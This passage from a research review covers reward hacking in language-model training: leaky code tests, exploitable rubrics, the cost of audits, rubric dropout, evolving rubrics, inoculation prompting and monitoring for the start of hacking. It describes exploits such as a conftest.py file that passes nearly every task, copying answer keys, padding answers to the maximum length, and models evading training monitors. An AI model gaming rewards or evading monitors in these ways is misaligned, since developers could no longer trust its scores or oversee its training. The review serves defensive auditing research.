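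Most of the first gain didn't come from the attacks:

| Training of the 9B model | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.329 |
| Model-written tasks and rubrics | 0.424 |
| The same, with the instructions for writing them revised during training | 0.506 |
| The same, with attacks and repairs | 0.533 |

Revising the instructions added 8.2 points, and the attacks and repairs added another 2.7. The split might have been different if the attacks and repairs had been added first, but no version had the attacks without the revised instructions. Dai and colleagues report one score for each version and didn't repeat the breakdown with the larger model. RRI also keeps repairing rubrics during training, so the 2.7 points don't come only from auditing the rubrics beforehand.

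Writing tasks such as discharge summaries account for about 10.6 points of the 9B model's 10.9-point average gain. They make up only 142 of the 525 tasks, but their score rose from 0.199 to 0.590, while consultation and research tasks each gained half a point. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the fixed form of discharge summaries, which model-written rubrics tend to reward whatever the content. With the 27B model, the three kinds of task contributed about equally.

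The larger model also improved in fields that its training didn't cover. On PRBench Hard, a set of finance and legal tasks, RRI raised its score by 6.6 points, compared with 1.2 for plain training on model-written tasks. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the attacks from the effect of the revised instructions either.

### When leaky tests hardly mattered

Rajan cites a less encouraging result from Chuyifei Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026). The experiment, whose plan was registered in advance, examined how leaky tests affect training on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems for beginners. Rajan reports a difference of 0.20 points on held-out problems.

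The leaks were natural false positives, which are wrong programs that a test suite happens to accept. Such a leak usually affects only one problem, so a model rewarded for a wrong answer there learns little it can use elsewhere, and on easy problems it will often find a correct program anyway. A model can learn an exploit like the `conftest.py` file much more easily, because it works on nearly every task in a benchmark. The MBPP result is therefore good evidence that small, scattered leaks can be harmless, but it provides little evidence about shared ones.

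An overall average can also hide larger effects on particular problems. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* separately analyzes the tasks most exposed to leaks, in groups of only 10 to 47 tasks. The gaps range from 0.96 to 3.50 points, depending on how exposure is defined. The largest gap, from a group of ten, falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, though some smaller gaps meet it.

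Held-out accuracy also wouldn't reveal the wider misbehaviour that researchers have found in models trained to hack their rewards. The evidence on accuracy is mixed, since Rajan also cites Arctic-SWE, a project that strengthened the tests in three collections of coding tasks and reported better training results.

### Whether the scores become truer

If weak tests inflate benchmark scores, models should do better on hackable tasks than on others. They do on SWE-bench Verified, but mostly because attackers can only hack tasks that are passable. When Rajan allowed for this, models still did better on the tasks hacked in at least two of three attack runs (p = 0.014). Rajan calls the effect real but modest, and 35 of the 39 passable tasks were hackable, which left very few for comparison.

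A more direct method is to check whether passing solutions are correct. Rajan replayed successful runs from the Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard on 22 tasks, and 4 of the 142 runs that passed again (2.8%) had wrong solutions. Most of these tasks were chosen because their tests checked few of the requirements, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. On DeepSWE, Rajan confirmed wrong patches in 0.9% of passes. Both figures are lower bounds.

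Weak tests therefore seem to raise current leaderboard scores by a few points at most. Leaving answers where the agent can find them can raise scores more. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, cleaning the repository history lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by nearly 7 points.

General repairs to a benchmark don't necessarily stop it from passing submissions that should fail. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench repaired many tasks for version 2.1 but fixed none of the faults behind Rajan's four cases. An auditor who wants more accurate scores should rerun submissions that passed before on the revised grader and see which now fail.

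### What an audit costs

Automated attacks on code graders are cheap. Rajan paid $1.43 in model fees for the first attack on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Checking patches from existing training data cost $45.88 for SWE-smith, or about five cents per patch, and $26.75 for R2E-Gym. The audit of 400 runs from Open-SWE-Traces cost $2.51. These figures exclude the computing time for running the tests and Rajan's own work.

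Repairs by people cost far more. The 404 hours that engineers spent on SWE-bench Pro would come to about $40,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Rajan could still hack nearly a quarter of the sampled tasks afterwards, but didn't attack the original version in the same way, so it's unclear how much the repairs reduced that share. Some of the hours probably went to fixing other faults, since OpenAI had estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

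For rubrics, the extra compute goes mainly to a series of model calls for each question. Yang and colleagues found that the search stopped early for more than half of their questions. These calls happen once, before training, whereas a better judge uses more compute at every training step.

### Hiding criteria during training

Other methods leave the rubric as written and change the training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) hides a random share of the criteria at each training step. It scores all 16 responses to a question on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are comparable. The idea is that a model can't rely on a trick for satisfying one criterion if that criterion often doesn't count.

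They trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the model's answers to questions from other benchmarks. These are its scores for the 8B model, in percent:

| Benchmark | Best score without dropout | Steps 400–600, no dropout | Steps 400–600, half the criteria hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard (medicine) | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
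| ResearchQA (research questions) | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have given a better model on both benchmarks than continuing with dropout. But luck slightly inflates the score of the best of 30 checkpoints, and finding that checkpoint requires regular grading by a judge that costs at least 20 times as much per word. In a separate comparison on the medical questions, hiding 60% of the criteria was half a point worse than hiding none. Each result comes from a single run.

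The mathematics explains why dropout can't replace an audit. Let $u$ be the amount by which a response beats its group's average, in points. If each criterion disappears with probability $f$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[u]=(1-f)\,u_{\text{full}},\qquad \operatorname{Var}[u]=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Here $u_{\text{full}}$ is the advantage under the whole rubric, $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $\delta_k$ is the response's result on that criterion minus the group's average. The first equation means that dropout shrinks every advantage by the same proportion, so an exploit that scores highest under the full rubric still scores highest on average.

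The difference is in the noise. Suppose an exploit has an advantage of 6 points and $f$ is one half. If the advantage all comes from one criterion, it will be 6 at some steps and 0 at others. If it comes from six criteria worth a point each, it will usually be between 2 and 4. The average is 3 in both cases, but the first signal varies much more, which may make the exploit harder to learn. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established it.

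Hiding criteria at random is less effective against an exploit that satisfies many criteria at once, such as a long answer that mentions every topic. It is also less effective when criteria are near-duplicates, because with half the criteria hidden, two copies of the same requirement are both hidden only a quarter of the time. A variant that hides similar criteria together did better at all three model sizes.

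Dropout can't add a missing penalty either. If no criterion penalizes a false statement about Paris, none of the reduced rubrics will. Dropout is best used alongside an audit, as protection that takes little effort against faults the audit missed. Another training-time method gives extra weight to the criteria on which responses differ most. It did worse than changing nothing, with a late score of 27.0% on HealthBench-Hard.

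### Updating the rubric as the model learns

A rubric can also change along with the model. EvoRubrics trains a rubric writer together with the model and rewards the writer for criteria that distinguish between the model's answers. SibylSense keeps a memory of criteria on which a reference answer beats the model's answers. As the model improves, its new answers replace the old ones, so the system has to find criteria that the model doesn't yet meet.

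On Dai and colleagues' 9B model, EvoRubrics scored 0.493 and SibylSense scored 0.502, close to the 0.506 that RRI reached without attacks and below the 0.533 of the full RRI method. Dai and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves and tuned none of the systems, so small differences mean little.

These methods respond to what the model does, including tricks an attacker might not think of. But the model has to produce an exploit before the rubric can adapt to it. An audit beforehand can remove exploits the model hasn't found yet, so the two approaches work well together. A changing rubric needs repeated audits, because an attack on last week's version doesn't test criteria added since then. Developers should save each version and attack a sample of them during training.

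### Watching for the start of hacking

CHERRL, the test environment with planted biases, includes an agent that searches training logs for the start of reward hacking. Researchers can check the agent's answers because they know which bias the model is exploiting. They can't check them this way in ordinary training, where no bias has been planted and they don't know in advance what the model will exploit.

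Yang, Guo and colleagues took a rising score from the training judge and a falling score from the stronger judge as a warning sign. A constant gap between the scores is no cause for concern, because one judge may simply be stricter. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Some warning signs are visible without a judge. For example, late in the science run without dropout, every answer ran to the maximum length.

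Monitoring can't replace an audit, because it detects an exploit only after the model has started to learn it. By then the developers may have to throw away part of the run. Monitoring is still needed alongside an audit, since some biases take hundreds of steps to appear. An auditor can also confirm the suspicious answers that monitoring flags and trace them to a loophole.

A developer can also use a monitor to withhold reward from suspicious runs. This makes the monitor part of the reward, so the model may learn to evade it. Rajan cites two studies in which models evaded monitors during training. A developer who uses a monitor this way therefore needs to audit it too.

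### Changing what the model learns from a hack

Inoculation prompting aims to limit the damage from hacking, on the assumption that some will happen. The training prompt permits the hack, for example by stating that the model may do whatever makes the tests pass. The model should then learn that it may hack when it has permission, rather than that it should cheat whenever it can. Later prompts omit the permission.

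Inoculation addresses a different problem from an audit. The loophole still earns reward, so the model spends training effort on the exploit and may never learn the task. A benchmark with the same loophole would still give misleading scores. A good fix is preferable where one exists, so inoculation makes most sense for loopholes that the audit missed or that nobody can close without rejecting honest work.

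### Whether repairs leave subtler exploits

Closing the easy loopholes may leave a model with only the subtle ones, which people are less likely to notice. Dai and colleagues found some signs of this in the run that imitated expert reports, where faulty answer keys rose from 28% of cases in the first half of training to 35% in the second. They suggest that as the easier flaws disappear, the remaining cases concentrate on things the system can't check on its own. In the medical runs, however, the mix of faults hardly changed. The CHERRL experiments are another reason for concern, because the bias that took longest to appear on HealthBench also did the most damage.

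The main reply is that exploits that are hard for an auditor to find are often hard for a model to find too, and a model can't learn an exploit it never tries. Leaving the obvious loophole open wouldn't help either, since the model would learn to use it.

But removing an obvious exploit also removes a useful warning. If a model copies an answer key from an open folder, its developers learn that it will cheat when it can, and they lose that signal when they remove the folder. They can get it back by planting an answer key in a separate test, as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* does, and keeping that test out of training. Developers therefore don't need to leave a known loophole in the reward, though they have good reason to keep monitoring the model after an audit.

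### When one model fills every role

In *Rubric Armor*, a single model writes the rubric, attacks it, confirms the defects, repairs them and reviews the repairs. Rajan's attackers, test writers and reviewers are all Claude models. If such a model treats a wrong dose as correct, it won't use that dose to attack the rubric, and it would miss the defect as a judge.

Tests with other graders suggest that the improvements are not just an effect of using one particular model as the grader. Dai and colleagues ran a version of RRI in which an untrained copy of the 9B model filled every role except that of the model in training. The method gained 10.3 points over plain training on model-written tasks when that copy graded the answers, and 12.3 points when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 graded the same answers. Yang and colleagues gave their repaired rubrics to five other graders from four companies, and accuracy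 rose with all five.

These results show that the repairs help on average, but many shared blind spots could remain. Models from different companies may also have learned the same mistakes from similar text. For code, the best remedy is to run the exploit and the repair, because execution doesn't depend on a model's opinion. For written answers, an auditor should at least have a person or an unrelated model confirm the defects, since that step decides what gets fixed. The facts in the rubric need an outside check most of all, because further attacks by the model that wrote them are unlikely to expose a wrong answer key.
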